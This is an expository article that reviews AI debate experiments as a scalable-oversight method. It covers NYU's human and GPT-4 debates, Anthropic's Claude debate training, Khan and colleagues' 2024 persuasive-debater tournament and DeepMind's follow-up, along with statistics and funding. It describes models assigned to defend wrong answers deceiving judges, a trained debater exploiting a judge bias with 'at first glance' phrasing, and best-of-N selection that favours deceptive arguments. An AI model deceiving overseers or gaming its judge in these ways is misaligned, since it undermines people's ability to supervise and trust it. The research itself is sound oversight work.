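Debate seems to have helped mostly in cases where a lone expert would have lied. Dishonest consultants deceived their judges 40% of the time. Judges who heard a single consultant were right 74% of the time overall, so if exactly half of the consultants were dishonest, judges were right about 88% of the time when the consultant was honest. Judges of debates were right 84% of the time, which suggests that adding an opponent lowers accuracy by a few points when the first expert is honest and raises it by about 24 points when the first expert is dishonest. A supervisor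 who already had good reason to trust the expert would therefore gain little or nothing from debate.

Debates also took fewer rounds than consultancies, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001). The paper describes debates as 68% as long as consultancies, measured in rounds. The difference in the amount of text to read was smaller, because debaters used more of their character allowance. Together they wrote about 1,300 characters per round, compared with about 1,000 for a consultant. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 3,600 characters per debate and 4,000 per consultancy.

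Consultants quoted slightly more per round than the two debaters together, and over a whole session they revealed much more of the story. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges have no reason to trust a consultant's unsupported claims, so consultants must rely on quotations. In a debate, a claim becomes more credible when the opponent fails to refute it, even without a supporting quotation. This matches the 2018 proposal's account of how debate would work, but the experiment did not test the explanation separately.

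Judges in consultancy scored worse on average than the −1 they could have got by reporting 50% confidence at the start and stopping. The deduction for length and the judges' overconfidence both contributed. A judge who was right 74% of the time and always reported 74% confidence would have averaged about −0.98 after three continuations.

To measure how well confidence matched accuracy, the researchers grouped judgments into confidence bands ten percentage points wide and compared the average confidence in each band with the share of correct judgments. The average gap was smaller in debate than in consultancy. Below 90% confidence, judges tended to be too cautious in debates and too confident in consultancies. Above 90%, they were too confident in both. When judges of debates were at least 95% sure, they were right only 88% of the time. This is a problem for using debate as a method of supervision,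 since a supervisor would be least likely to check these judgments.

### Why judges chose wrong answers

The researchers read every debate and consultancy that ended in a wrong judgment and tagged each with one or more causes. Their percentages for each cause are consistent with 24 wrong judgments in debates and 25 in consultancies, so a single case changes a percentage by about four points.

In 52% of the consultancy errors, the judge failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, as in the consultancy about "The Cool War." The most common problem in debates, found in 46% of the errors, was that the honest debater did not present important evidence from the story. In 38%, the judge missed a clear argument from the honest debater, and in 29%, the dishonest debater exploited a mistaken intuition the judge had.

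Judges also ended some debates too soon. In a quarter of the debate errors, they decided after a single round, before either side could respond to the other. In another 8%, they stopped immediately after changing their minds, so neither debater could address their new reasoning. One judge moved to 70% confidence in the wrong answer after the opening speeches and ended the debate, reasoning that follow-up was unlikely. Michael and colleagues suggest that requiring one more round in such cases would prevent many of these errors.

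The researchers also conclude that with more capable experts, errors should become rarer in debate, because honest debaters would miss less evidence, and more common in consultancy, because dishonest consultants would hide evidence more skilfully. The argument about consultancy is convincing, but the one about debate is less so, because dishonest debaters would improve as well. The researchers acknowledge this and call for further experiments.

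The error analysis cannot show how much the dishonest debaters could have improved, because their mistakes mostly occurred in debates that the judge got right. Some of them certainly could have done better. In one of the five randomly chosen human debates included in the paper, the dishonest debater spent the entire second speech asking the judge for a vote because it would make the debater happy. The judge put 99% on the right answer. Michael and colleagues accept that judge accuracy may have been high partly because dishonest debaters gave up too easily or never found the best strategies.

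The researchers saw few of the obfuscated arguments that had stopped OpenAI's physics debates. They attribute this to the many differences between the two sets of experiments, including the use of quotations, which the physics debates lacked. The problem could still appear with harder questions. The judges in this experiment also had no strong opinions to overcome, and the debaters' only advantage was access to a story that takes about half an hour to read.

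### How firm the ten-point difference is

When the paper appeared, one critic argued that its main result amounted to almost nothing. The experiment tested debate and consultancy with both humans and GPT-4 as debaters and consultants, making four conditions. Accuracy differed significantly only between the two human conditions (p = 0.04). If debate and consultancy were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 4% of the time. Four conditions allow six pairwise comparisons, and a strict correction for six tests would require a p-value below about 0.008.

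The researchers replied that they had not corrected for the other five comparisons because the human comparison was their main one. They had expected beforehand that debate and consultancy would differ most with skilled debaters. They added that each debate took about two person-hours, which kept the sample small. Having expected the result in advance is a good reason not to correct for the other comparisons, but a p-value of 0.04 is weak evidence even without a correction.

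The p-value is also very close to the conventional threshold of 0.05. The error percentages imply that judges were right in 130 of 154 debates and 71 of 96 consultancies. A standard two-sided test on these counts gives p = 0.043, and the same test on the rounded figures of 84% and 74% gives 0.054. If judges had been wrong in one more debate, the p-value would have been 0.059. A continuity correction, which many statisticians apply to this test, gives about 0.063 on the original counts.

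P-values of 0.043 and 0.059 represent nearly the same strength of evidence, so none of this makes the positive result negative. The 95% confidence interval is more informative. It runs from about zero to about 21 percentage points, so the data are compatible with almost no benefit or with one twice the best estimate, which is still ten points. Anyone can repeat these calculations on the data that Michael, Rein and Bowman (2023) released.

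The test also assumes that the sessions were independent, but they were not. To save reading time, two or three participants would read a story and then debate several questions about it before different judges. Stories had almost three debates each on average, and some questions were debated more than once. If some stories were much easier than others, the real uncertainty would be larger than the test implies.

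In an appendix, Michael and colleagues check whether the choice of story affected the outcome by comparing the variance in outcomes within stories with the variance overall. If the choice of story had a strong effect, sessions about the same story would tend to end the same way, and the variance within stories would be lower than the overall variance. In debates, the variance was 0.15 within stories and 0.13 overall. In consultancies, it was 0.19 within stories and 0.20 overall. This is reassuring, although there were too few sessions per story to detect a small effect.

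Differences between judges were a more serious concern. Two judges, both members of the research team, were right in all 36 debates they judged between them. Accuracy in the other debates was about 80%. That figure cannot be compared directly with the 74% for consultancy, because the same two people also judged consultancies, less accurately. A statistical model in the appendix allows for differences in judges' skill, both in general and in each condition. In this model, accuracy is still higher in debate than in consultancy (p = 0.0487). Its estimates for a typical judge, converted from log-odds, are about 86% in a debate and 75% in a consultancy.

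This model cannot correct for everything that changed during the seven months of data collection. The team began collecting debates in February but developed the consultancy condition only in June. By then, some participants had left, others had joined, and those who stayed had months of practice. If practice at judging helped them in consultancies, the experiment understates the advantage of debate. But they had much more experience with debates than with consultancies, which could have exaggerated that advantage. The feedback sessions concentrated on the newer conditions and may have partly made up for the difference in experience. Randomly assigning sessions to the two conditions over the same period would have removed the problem.

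Later experiments with human judges make it less likely that the result was due to chance, although they used models as debaters. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19 after debates or consultancies with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. Across 448 sessions in each condition, judges were right 70.1% of the time after debate and 60.0% after consultancy (p < 0.01), again a gap of about ten points. Michael was also a co-author of this study. Most of the advantage came from judges with mainstream views about the pandemic. Among sceptics, the gap was 4.7 points and not statistically significant.

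In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), each participant answered one question about a little-known scientific or technological development. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, argued both sides in debates and served as the consultant. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028, corrected for multiple tests), while consultancy left it almost unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. Final accuracy was about nine points higher with debate, but the percentages are consistent with only 92 judges in debate and 80 in consultancy, too few to rule out chance as the cause of that gap. The debate judges also started out ten points less accurate, so they had more mistakes to correct.

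## The first language-model debaters and the passage from NYU to the labs

In July 2023, the NYU team added GPT-4 to its debating platform. The model argued both sides of 87 debates and served as the consultant in 76 consultancies, while people still judged them all. Judges were right in 78% of these debates and 80% of the consultancies. When people argued, judges had been right ten percentage points more often in debates than in consultancies, but Michael and colleagues detected no difference with GPT-4.

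### GPT-4 as debater and consultant

The team gave GPT-4 very long prompts. Each contained two complete stories and transcripts of human sessions about them as examples, followed by the story for the new session. The team instructed the model never to concede, to support its claims with quotations, and to point out flaws in the other side's case.

| | GPT-4 debate | GPT-4 consultancy | Human debate | Human consultancy |
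|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accuracy | 78% | 80% | 84% | 74% |
| Average number of rounds | 3.8 | 4.2 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| New quoted characters per round (limit 500) | 127 | 169 | 362 | 402 |
| Share of quoted material already quoted before | 35% | 26% | 3% | 2% |
| Average judge score | −1.20 | −1.16 | −0.89 | −1.24 |

Two GPT-4 debaters together gave judges about a third as much new quotation per round as two people did. More than a third of what they quoted had already appeared in the debate, although the prompt contained two instructions not to reuse a quotation. Repetition explains only part of the shortfall, because GPT-4 quoted only about 195 characters per round even with the repeats included. Multiplying the averages suggests that a whole GPT-4 debate revealed about 1.7% of the story, half as much as a human debate. Judges complained in feedback sessions that it was hard to get new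 quotations out of the model.

The model also did little to answer its opponent. Judges rated how well debaters responded to each other's arguments on a scale from 1 to 5, and people averaged 2.5 while GPT-4 averaged 1.6 (p < 10⁻⁹). The gap for quality of evidence was smaller, with people at 2.5 and GPT-4 at 2.2. A debate in which neither side answers the other is not much more than two consultancies, so it makes sense that a second GPT-4 debater added little.

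During GPT-4 debates, judges often gave probabilities between 50% and 60%. Like judges in both kinds of consultancy, they scored below the −1 they would have earned by stopping immediately.

When GPT-4 was the consultant, judges were right 87% of the time if it defended the wrong answer and 74% of the time if it defended the right one. With human consultants, judges were more accurate when the consultant defended the right answer. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges get a strong sign that GPT-4 is defending the wrong answer when they catch it in a clumsy lie or get it to make a good case for the other answer. Judges get no such sign when the consultant is honest, so they may remain unsure.

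In the feedback sessions, judges advised each other to ask GPT-4 for a summary of the whole story or for its view of the other answer, because its replies often revealed which answer was correct. They also found it useful to look for quotations unrelated to the claims around them. Some of their advice came from ordinary experience with chatbots, such as telling the model to "only reply with quotes or I'll vote against you".

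Judges were right 87% of the time with a dishonest GPT-4 and 74% of the time with an honest one, which fits 33 and 28 correct judgments out of 38 each. Chance could easily produce a gap of five judgments (p is about 0.15), so the data do not establish that judges did better when GPT-4 was dishonest. The evidence that GPT-4 lied less well than people is much stronger. Judges were right 60% of the time with dishonest people, and the difference between 60% and 87% has a p-value of about 0.007 if half of the consultants in each condition were dishonest.

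Success against a GPT-4 consultant also seems to have depended heavily on the judge. In the statistical model that Michael and colleagues used to allow for judges' skill, judges varied much more in this condition than in the other three. Converted from log-odds, its estimates imply that a typical judge was right about 86% of the time, a judge one standard deviation below average about 52%, and a judge one standard deviation above average about 97%. These estimates are rough, since they rest on 76 sessions. One possible explanation is that some judges had learned how to question GPT-4 effectively and others had not. If so, the 80% average is a poor guide to how an untrained supervisor would have done.

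### Did skill make the difference?

Michael and colleagues see a trend across the four conditions. When more skilled human debaters replaced GPT-4, judge accuracy rose by six points in debate and fell by six in consultancy, which fits what they expected from more capable experts.

The evidence for the trend is weak. Neither change is statistically significant by itself, and a test of whether debate's advantage was larger with people than with GPT-4, calculated from the same counts, gives a p-value of about 0.13. The absence of a gap with GPT-4 is also uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for debate's advantage there runs from about −15 to +10 percentage points. The upper end is about the size of the gap the team found with people.

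Unlike the human debaters, GPT-4 had been trained by OpenAI to be helpful and honest, and Michael and colleagues think this may be part of the reason it lied badly. They also accept that they may not have worked hard enough on its prompt. The printed version appears to contain a mistake. The team converted its character limits into words by dividing by five, which turns 250 characters of quotation into 50 words, but the end of the prompt allows 250 words. GPT-4 quoted less than either limit allowed, so the mistake can't explain the shortage of quotations, but it does suggest that the prompt could have been better.

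Early in 2024, Khan, Hughes and colleagues reported in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* that debate did beat consultancy with a newer version of GPT-4 when they selected its most persuasive arguments. The tie in 2023 came from one model with one prompt, so it does not show that debate between language models fails in general.

### Anthropic trains Claude to debate

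Meanwhile, Anthropic was trying to train a model to debate. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes experiments with versions of Claude 2, the company's model at the time. The experiments followed a research agenda that Samuel Bowman, who co-wrote the NYU paper, had drafted with Tamera Lanham of Anthropic.

Bowman and Lanham's agenda drops the strict rules of the OpenAI physics debates. Debaters would argue freely, and the judge would read the whole exchange. Debaters and judge would train together, so that debaters learned what persuades the judge and the judge learned which arguments to trust. The judge could leave the debate undecided if neither side made a complete and convincing case. They meant this to limit the damage from obfuscated arguments, though it would leave some questions unanswered.

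Radhakrishnan tested a simpler version with just one argument per side, because in earlier attempts at Anthropic, models had not engaged with their opponents and had lost coherence over several rounds. Neither debater saw the other's argument, but each could try to answer the most obvious objections in advance. The format resembled NYU's single-turn study of 2022, except that the judge was a model and could not see the text. The judge also had to choose an answer every time, which Radhakrishnan said was for simplicity.

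The questions came from QuALITY, with two answer options each. He used 1,586 of them for training and kept 500 for testing. In every training debate, one copy of the model wrote an argument for answer A and another wrote one for answer B. The judge then gave each answer a numerical score, or logit, which is higher the more likely the model finds that answer. If ℓ_A and ℓ_B are the two scores, the rewards were

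r_A = ℓ_A − ℓ_B and r_B = ℓ_B − ℓ_A.

One side's gain was the other's loss, as in the 2018 proposal, and the reward did not depend on which answer was correct. At first, each argument also earned a reward from a separate model that rated its general quality, but further experiments showed this was unnecessary. Only the judge's training used the answer key. The judge learned to predict the correct answer from the two arguments, using part of the training questions.

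Radhakrishnan measured the debaters' persuasiveness with Elo ratings, the system that chess players use to turn wins and losses into a measure of strength. The ratings rose during training, and they rose further with best-of-N, in which he drew several arguments from the model and kept the one that made the judge most confident. To save computation, he compared each candidate with a dummy argument, a single sentence that only asserted the other answer.

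The judge's accuracy on the test questions also rose, from 73.1% before training to 74.7% after 25 steps and 77.7% after 50. A blind judge (Radhakrishnan's term for a naive judge), trained on the same questions but without seeing arguments, stayed at about 67%. The 4.6-point gain seems to have come from better judging, not better debaters, because Radhakrishnan averaged over the same collection of debaters at each stage. He had hoped that stronger debaters would also make the judge more accurate, but found no strong effect. The judge was still much less accurate when the honest debater was weaker than the dishonest one, although the fully trained judge did better in these debates than the untrained one.

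A blind judge with no knowledge of the text should be right only half the time, so 67% is a high starting point. The test questions were drawn at random from QuALITY and were not limited to fiction. One transcript in the post is about an article on how an American president might conceal an affair, a topic that a language model's training data covers to some extent. Claude's training data may also have included some of the texts, or the wording of the options may have given hints. Comparing the judge's accuracy with the blind judge's accounts for this, and by that measure the arguments raised accuracy by about six points before training and almost eleven after it.

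Before Radhakrishnan began training the judge alongside the debaters, debaters defending the wrong answer learned to open by granting that the right answer seemed correct "at first glance", then claim that a closer look favoured their own. The judge favoured this phrasing regardless of the evidence. The trick stopped being a problem once the judge was trained too, but Radhakrishnan expected that researchers would have to keep watching for others.

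Another transcript shows a weakness in the use of verified quotes. The question was whether a character had taken his companion in a flying machine to a time machine factory or to a prison. The correct answer was the prison. The argument for it relied on a passage in which the flying machine passes through a barred door, but the software marked this quotation as unverified, while every quotation in the argument for the factory passed the check. The software rejected quotations even for harmless copying errors, and the judge had instructions to trust only verified ones, so the check probably hurt the correct side in this debate.

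Radhakrishnan concludes that the method "shows promise, in a simple and constrained setting". He had tried it on a single dataset, without human judges. He thought the most important next step was to try more tasks, including some where the judge is a weaker model than the debaters. He also wanted to know whether debate would still work if the models were trying to defeat it. The judge gained from reading two opposed arguments, but the post has no consultancy condition, so it doesn't show whether that gain required an opponent.

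### What later teams reused

Khan and colleagues built their 2024 study on both pieces of work. They drew their questions from the same QuALITY science fiction and kept NYU's way of pairing answers, its hidden-passage design and its consultancy condition. They ran consultancy twice for every question, once for each answer. Their labels for verified and unverified quotations follow Radhakrishnan's.

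Khan and colleagues fixed the length of their debates at three rounds, and they give the early endings of NYU's debates as one reason. They also limited debaters to 150 words per argument and consultants to 300.

The team appears to have used the same shortcut as Anthropic to select persuasive arguments. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues explain in a footnote to *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) that the team compared each candidate with a dummy argument. Kenton and colleagues preferred to compare the candidates with one another, partly because they considered this more principled.

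Khan and colleagues also used 569 samples from the NYU transcripts, which Michael and colleagues had released in a form suited to training models, to train GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older and weaker OpenAI model, as a judge. They first removed the human judge's last comment, which often revealed which answer the judge was leaning towards. One version of the model learned to reply with only the letter of the correct answer. Its accuracy rose to about that of Anthropic's Claude 2.1, which had no special training. Another version learned to imitate the human judge's written reasoning before answering, and its accuracy fell. Khan and colleagues suspect that copying human reasoning kept the model from learning to weigh the arguments effectively.

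They also tried showing a judge a few of the human debates as examples, without training it. With up to four examples, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy rose by about six points, while GPT-3.5-Turbo got worse as they added more. Debates that human judges got wrong worked no better as examples than others, though the researchers had expected them to be the most instructive. NYU's data therefore helped somewhat to make model judges more accurate, but more as a set of debates with known answers than as a record of how people reason.

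Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind took most of their design from the 2024 paper. They based their procedures and prompts on it "whenever possible" and credit consultancy to NYU. They included QuALITY as one of their nine tasks to allow comparison with existing work. Two more tasks use GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions co-authored by Bowman, Julian Michael and David Rein. In one of these, the debaters can read a text that explains the answer, and in the other nobody can.

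Kenton and colleagues left out debates in which the judge asks questions, because Khan and colleagues had found that questions did not improve accuracy. When they reduced multiple-choice questions to two options, they generally paired the correct answer with a random wrong one instead of the best distractor, unlike the NYU experiments. This probably gave some dishonest debaters a less defensible answer.

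### Authors, affiliations and funding

Only Bowman was an author of QuALITY, both of NYU's 2022 studies, the 2023 experiment and the 2024 paper. The table shows how he and five others were involved, with their affiliations as printed in the papers.

| | NYU's 2022 debate studies | Michael and colleagues, 2023 | Khan and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samuel Bowman | Author of both | Author (NYU and Anthropic): design, writing, funding | Author (Anthropic): advice, editing |
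| Ethan Perez | Author of the single-turn study | – | Author (Anthropic and FAR AI): advice, ideas, editing |
| Julian Michael | – | Joint first author (NYU): led work on the platform | Thanked for technical insights |
| David Rein | – | Joint first author (NYU and Cohere): led work on the GPT-4 debater | Thanked for technical insights |
| Akbir Khan | – | Thanked for feedback on a draft | Lead author (University College London) |
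| Ansh Radhakrishnan | – | – | Author (Anthropic): advice |

Perez's involvement goes back furthest, to the 2019 reading-comprehension trial. In 2022, he and Bowman also co-authored *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. In a December 2023 talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman described debate between AI systems with a human moderator as the main part of an agenda he was pursuing with collaborators at NYU and Anthropic. He credited Lanham with helping to make the agenda coherent. Michael was still working on the problem in October 2024, when he gave his talk on the progress of debate research and what he thought it still lacked.

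The groups read each other's work before it came out. The NYU paper thanks Khan and two of his co-authors, John Hughes and Dan Valentine, for comments on a draft. Radhakrishnan's post thanks the same three, along with the NYU paper's joint first authors, Michael, Rein and Salsabila Mahdi.

The 2024 paper was led from University College London with Anthropic co-authors, so "Anthropic-affiliated" is only partly accurate. Four of its ten authors list Anthropic: Bowman, Perez, Radhakrishnan and Kshitij Sachan, who also lists Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Sachan helped to build the software, and the other three advised on the research. Another four authors, including Khan, list University College London. According to the contribution statement, Khan led the project and took part in all of it, Hughes ran the experiments with language models, and Valentine ran those with people. None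 of these three lists Anthropic.

The MATS Program, which trains researchers in AI safety, funded Hughes and Valentine for part of the project. Khan received funding from a British research council, his university and the Effective Ventures Fund. Anthropic and FAR AI, an AI safety research organisation, gave additional funding. A grant listing titled *Akbir Khan*, dated October 2023, shows $55,000 for computing power for debate experiments.

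Eric and Wendy Schmidt, Open Philanthropy and the US National Science Foundation funded the NYU experiment, according to its acknowledgements. Anthropic is not listed as a funder, although Bowman gave the company as one of his affiliations. OpenAI contributed credits and access to the version of GPT-4 that the team tested.

The Google DeepMind paper has eleven authors, who all list the company as their only employer. None of them was an author on the NYU experiment or the 2024 paper by Khan and colleagues. One of the eleven, Jonah Brown-Cohen, was the first author of the 2023 theoretical work on debates in which the honest side needs only limited computation. Kenton and colleagues mention only one contact with the earlier teams, a private communication about the order in which Khan's team had presented answers to its judges.

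The DeepMind team had no authors in common with the earlier studies, so its work is a more independent check on them than the work of Khan's team is on NYU's. Its staff and models were more independent than its method. For instance, if comparing debate with consultancy makes debate look better than it should, all three studies share the problem.

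## Model debaters optimised to persuade, 2024

NYU's 2023 experiment had tested only one model as a debater. In February 2024, Khan and colleagues reported on twenty model debaters of varying skill. They varied skill mostly through best-of-N, which selects the most persuasive arguments, whether or not they defend the right answer. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive.

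### Three rounds of fixed length

These were hidden-passage debates about science fiction stories from QuALITY. In each round, both debaters wrote at the same time, so they could see the arguments from earlier rounds but not the opponent's current one. Their prompts gave different advice for each round. Debaters were told first to give the context that someone who had not read the story would need, then to criticise the opponent's case, and then to answer the opponent's criticism. Without this advice, they often repeated themselves instead of engaging with the other side.

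| | NYU's live debates, 2023 | Model debates, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | The judge decides after each round | Three rounds |
| Order of speeches | Openings at the same time, then in turn | Always at the same time |
| Judge's role | Asks questions and gives probabilities after each round | Reads the finished debate |
| Limit for a debater | 750 characters, up to 250 of them quotation | 150 words, including quotations |
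| Limit for a consultant | 1,500 characters, up to 500 of them quotation | 300 words, including quotations |
| Quotations | Always exact | Labelled as verified or unverified |

The old and new limits are equal at five characters per word, the conversion NYU had used in its GPT-4 prompt. In practice, the team asked debaters for 100 words and rejected arguments shorter than 70 or longer than 150, because model judges favoured longer arguments even when they were worse.

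Khan and colleagues fixed debates at three rounds because debaters needed that many to criticise and then defend. The fixed length kept judges from stopping too early, as some of NYU's had done, but nobody could reply to a claim that first appeared in round three. They also tried up to six rounds, and model judges did best after one or two. In an interactive version, the judge could comment between rounds.

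The models wrote out their quotations, so they could misquote the story or invent a passage. Software searched the story for an exact match to each marked quotation, ignoring punctuation and capitalisation, and labelled the quotation verified or unverified. The judge was told to trust only verified quotations. The software did not check text that a debater left unmarked, so a debater could still lie about the story.

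Before each argument, the model also used a scratchpad, hidden from the judge and the opponent, to list flaws in the opponent's case and quotations it might use. People prepare like this in their heads or on paper, and NYU's debaters could take their time over it. Khan and colleagues compared prompts with and without the scratchpad and found that it made both GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1 considerably more persuasive.

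### How the team selected arguments

In best-of-N, the debater writes N drafts of its next argument, for example 16. Software removes the private notes and labels the quotations. A scoring model, which cannot see the story either, then reads the debate so far with each draft added. The opponent is still writing its argument, so the software supplies a dummy one: "My answer is the best choice, and my opponent is wrong." The scoring model must reply with a single letter, A or B. A draft's score is the logarithm of the probability that the scoring model gives to the letter of the debater's answer. The draft with the highest score goes into the debate.

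Khan and colleagues give an example about a narrator called Corrigan and a man called Gorb, who claims to be an alien. Two drafts argue that Corrigan does not see Gorb as a hero. Their scores are −0.00015 and −0.048, which correspond to probabilities of 99.98% and 95.4%. Both probabilities are very high because the dummy argument contains no evidence, so the choice depends on a small difference. The second draft quotes a line in which Corrigan admits he can appreciate Gorb's cleverness, which may explain its lower score.

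Critique-and-refinement improves one argument instead of choosing among several. After the debater writes an argument, a critic model that can read the story writes several short critiques. A scoring model rates how helpful each would be, and the debater rewrites the argument using the highest-rated one. When critiques had five bullet points, debaters tried to follow all of them and went over the word limit, so the team limited each critique to two.

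This method sometimes led dishonest debaters to concede, because a critic could ask for evidence that the story did not contain. Dishonest debaters were also more likely to mention the critique in their revised argument, which might have given them away. Khan and colleagues therefore rejected revisions that contained the word "critique". They also revised the prompts many times to make concessions rarer, for example by telling debaters they could ignore advice that would weaken their case.

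Neither method requires an answer key. The scoring model estimates whether a judge would choose the debater's answer, which it can do whether that answer is right or wrong. Both debaters get the same prompt and go through the same selection. A method that required an answer key would be of little use, because a supervisor who needed debate would not have one.

Selecting for persuasiveness also avoids rewarding debaters for conceding. Models often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, which revealed the right answer to the judge. When the team gave dishonest debaters a separate prompt with tips on deception, judge accuracy went up, but usually because the debaters admitted that they were defending the wrong answer. Someone choosing prompts by judge accuracy would have kept that prompt, but it scores badly on persuasiveness because a debater that concedes loses.

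### Measuring persuasiveness

Suppose that debaters D₁ and D₂ argue about n questions before a judge. The win rate of D₁ is

ω₁ = (number of questions on which the judge picks D₁'s answer) / n.

Some answers are easier to defend than others, so the debaters then swap answers and argue every question again. The average of D₁'s two win rates is ω̄₁. If it is above one half, D₁ is more persuasive than D₂, at least to this judge.

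Elo ratings put many debaters on one scale. If D₁ has rating E₁ and D₂ has rating E₂, the predicted win rate is

ω̄₁ = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

Khan and colleagues set the rating of Claude 2.1 without any selection to 0. On that scale, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 had a rating of 141 across all their model judges. Its predicted win rate against Claude 2.1 is therefore 1/(1 + 10^(−141/400)), or about 69%, compared with 50% for two debaters with equal ratings.

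These two debaters never met in the tournament, so the 69% is inferred from their results against other debaters. The team chose the ratings that minimised the squared errors in the predicted win rates, but some errors remain. GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16 had a rating of −60, which predicts a win rate of 41% against Claude 2.1 without selection. Khan and colleagues report that its actual win rate varied with the judge, from 42% with GPT-4-Turbo to 50% with Claude 2.1 and 53% with GPT-3.5-Turbo.

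With the answer key, each debater can also have one rating for defending correct answers, E^C, and another for defending wrong ones, E^I. The difference between them shows how much being right helps. It also predicts judge accuracy in self-play, where one copy of a model defends the correct answer and another copy defends the wrong one:

judge accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10^((E^I − E^C)/400)).

If being right is worth 200 points, the formula gives 76%, about the accuracy that GPT-4-Turbo reached as a judge of best-of-16 debates.

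### The tournament

The twenty debaters came from four models: GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and Claude 1.3. The debaters differed in how many drafts or critiques they used. A full round-robin would have taken 190 matches. The team instead used a Swiss tournament, which pairs players with similar scores, and stopped after four rounds and 40 matches. Each match covered 291 questions, and the debaters argued each question twice, swapping sides. GPT-4-Turbo judged the matches and had also scored the drafts. The table shows selected results.

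| Debater | Opponent | Debater's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-32 | GPT-3.5-Turbo, best-of-8 | 81.9% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, best-of-16 | GPT-3.5-Turbo, one draft | 77.4% |
| Claude 2.1, best-of-4 | Claude 2.1, one draft | 59.9% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, one draft | Claude 2.1, one draft | 58.2% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-4 | GPT-4-Turbo, 16 critiques | 56.6% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-16 | GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-4 | 53.4% |
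| GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-16 | GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-32 | 50.5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-16 | GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-8 | 50.4% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, 16 critiques | GPT-4-Turbo, one draft | 50.4% |

Khan and colleagues found that models were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer, and that this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. They then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 other questions. The higher a debater's rating, the more often GPT-4-Turbo picked the correct answer.

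The growing advantage and the rising accuracy are largely the same result. The self-play formula implies that the more being right helps a debater, the more often judges of its self-play debates should be right. The self-play debates still add evidence, because they show that the pattern holds for new questions. But nineteen of the twenty debaters are versions of three models, so they are not twenty independent tests.

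Khan and colleagues report that GPT-4-Turbo's skill stopped rising beyond best-of-16. For best-of-32, they had also raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's drafts more varied, from 0.8 to 1.0, and they note that this may have been too high. The individual matches suggest that the gains had mostly ended earlier, as best-of-8, best-of-16 and best-of-32 were practically tied. With 291 questions argued both ways round, chance alone can move a win rate by about four points. Critiques did even less for GPT-4-Turbo, although they helped Claude 2.1.

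Part of the benefit of best-of-N may also have come from fitting arguments to one particular judge. When GPT-4-Base scored the drafts and GPT-4-Turbo still judged, accuracy was lower and less strongly linked to debater skill. GPT-4-Base is a version of GPT-4 without the later training that turns a model into an assistant. The comparison is imperfect because the team reused the ratings from the original tournament, and because GPT-4-Base was a poor scorer, with a strong bias towards answers labelled with a particular letter.

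Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo also judged more accurately when debaters had higher ratings, even though GPT-4-Turbo had selected the arguments. The link between debater skill and judge accuracy therefore does not require the same model to select the arguments and judge the debate. But a developer who used a model to select arguments meant for people could expect to lose some of the gain in accuracy.

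### More persuasive consultants

The team also applied best-of-N and critique-and-refinement to consultants. As the consultants became more persuasive, GPT-4-Turbo became less accurate as a judge.

Some of this decline follows from how consultancy works. Suppose a consultant persuades the judge in a share c of the cases where it is right and a share w of those where it is wrong. It is right half the time, so its overall win rate is (c + w)/2. The judge is correct when a right consultant succeeds or a wrong one fails, so judge accuracy is (c + 1 − w)/2. Because c cannot exceed 1, accuracy is at most 1.5 minus the win rate. If a consultant persuades the judge 80% of the time, accuracy is at most 70%, and if it always persuades the judge, accuracy is exactly 50%. Khan and colleagues include this last point when they fit trend lines to their data.

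Self-play debate has no such ceiling. One copy loses whenever the other wins, so the average win rate is always 50%, however persuasive the model is. The contrast between rising accuracy in debate and falling accuracy in consultancy therefore results partly from how the two measures are defined. But the arithmetic also reflects a real weakness of relying on a single adviser who might be wrong, since a judge who always believes the adviser learns nothing.

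In the experiment, choosing among many drafts helped consultants arguing for wrong answers more than those arguing for right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that this is because training on people's ratings (RLHF) leaves models good at defending correct answers but bad at defending wrong ones. Arguments for correct answers would then have little room for improvement, while the extra drafts for a wrong answer may include deceptive approaches that a single draft would have lacked.

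### Why did the honest debater gain more?

In debate, the same selection helped the honest side more than the dishonest side. Khan and colleagues see this as support for the 2018 claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, although they call it "weak evidence" for what would happen under optimal play. On this account, a dishonest debater gains less from its own improvement because a better opponent can expose more of its weak points.

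The draft scores partly fit this account. Drafts for wrong answers varied much more in persuasiveness, so selection should have helped the dishonest side more, as it did in consultancy. Some effect of having an opponent seems to have outweighed this advantage. The scoring model's persuasiveness ratings also rose from round to round for correct answers and fell for wrong ones.

However, judge accuracy did not rise with extra rounds. In another appendix, Khan and colleagues infer from this that the dishonest debater becomes more persuasive to model judges as a debate goes on, which conflicts with the trend in the drafts' scores. The judge's decisions are probably the better guide, because the judge read real arguments, while each draft was scored against a dummy argument. If so, exposing lies over several rounds is not a good explanation of why debate worked here.

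Another possible explanation is that training the models to be honest made them bad liars, as Michael and colleagues had suspected of GPT-4. An honest debater would have an advantage over such an opponent whether or not truth is easier to defend. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that debate might not work with deceptive models.

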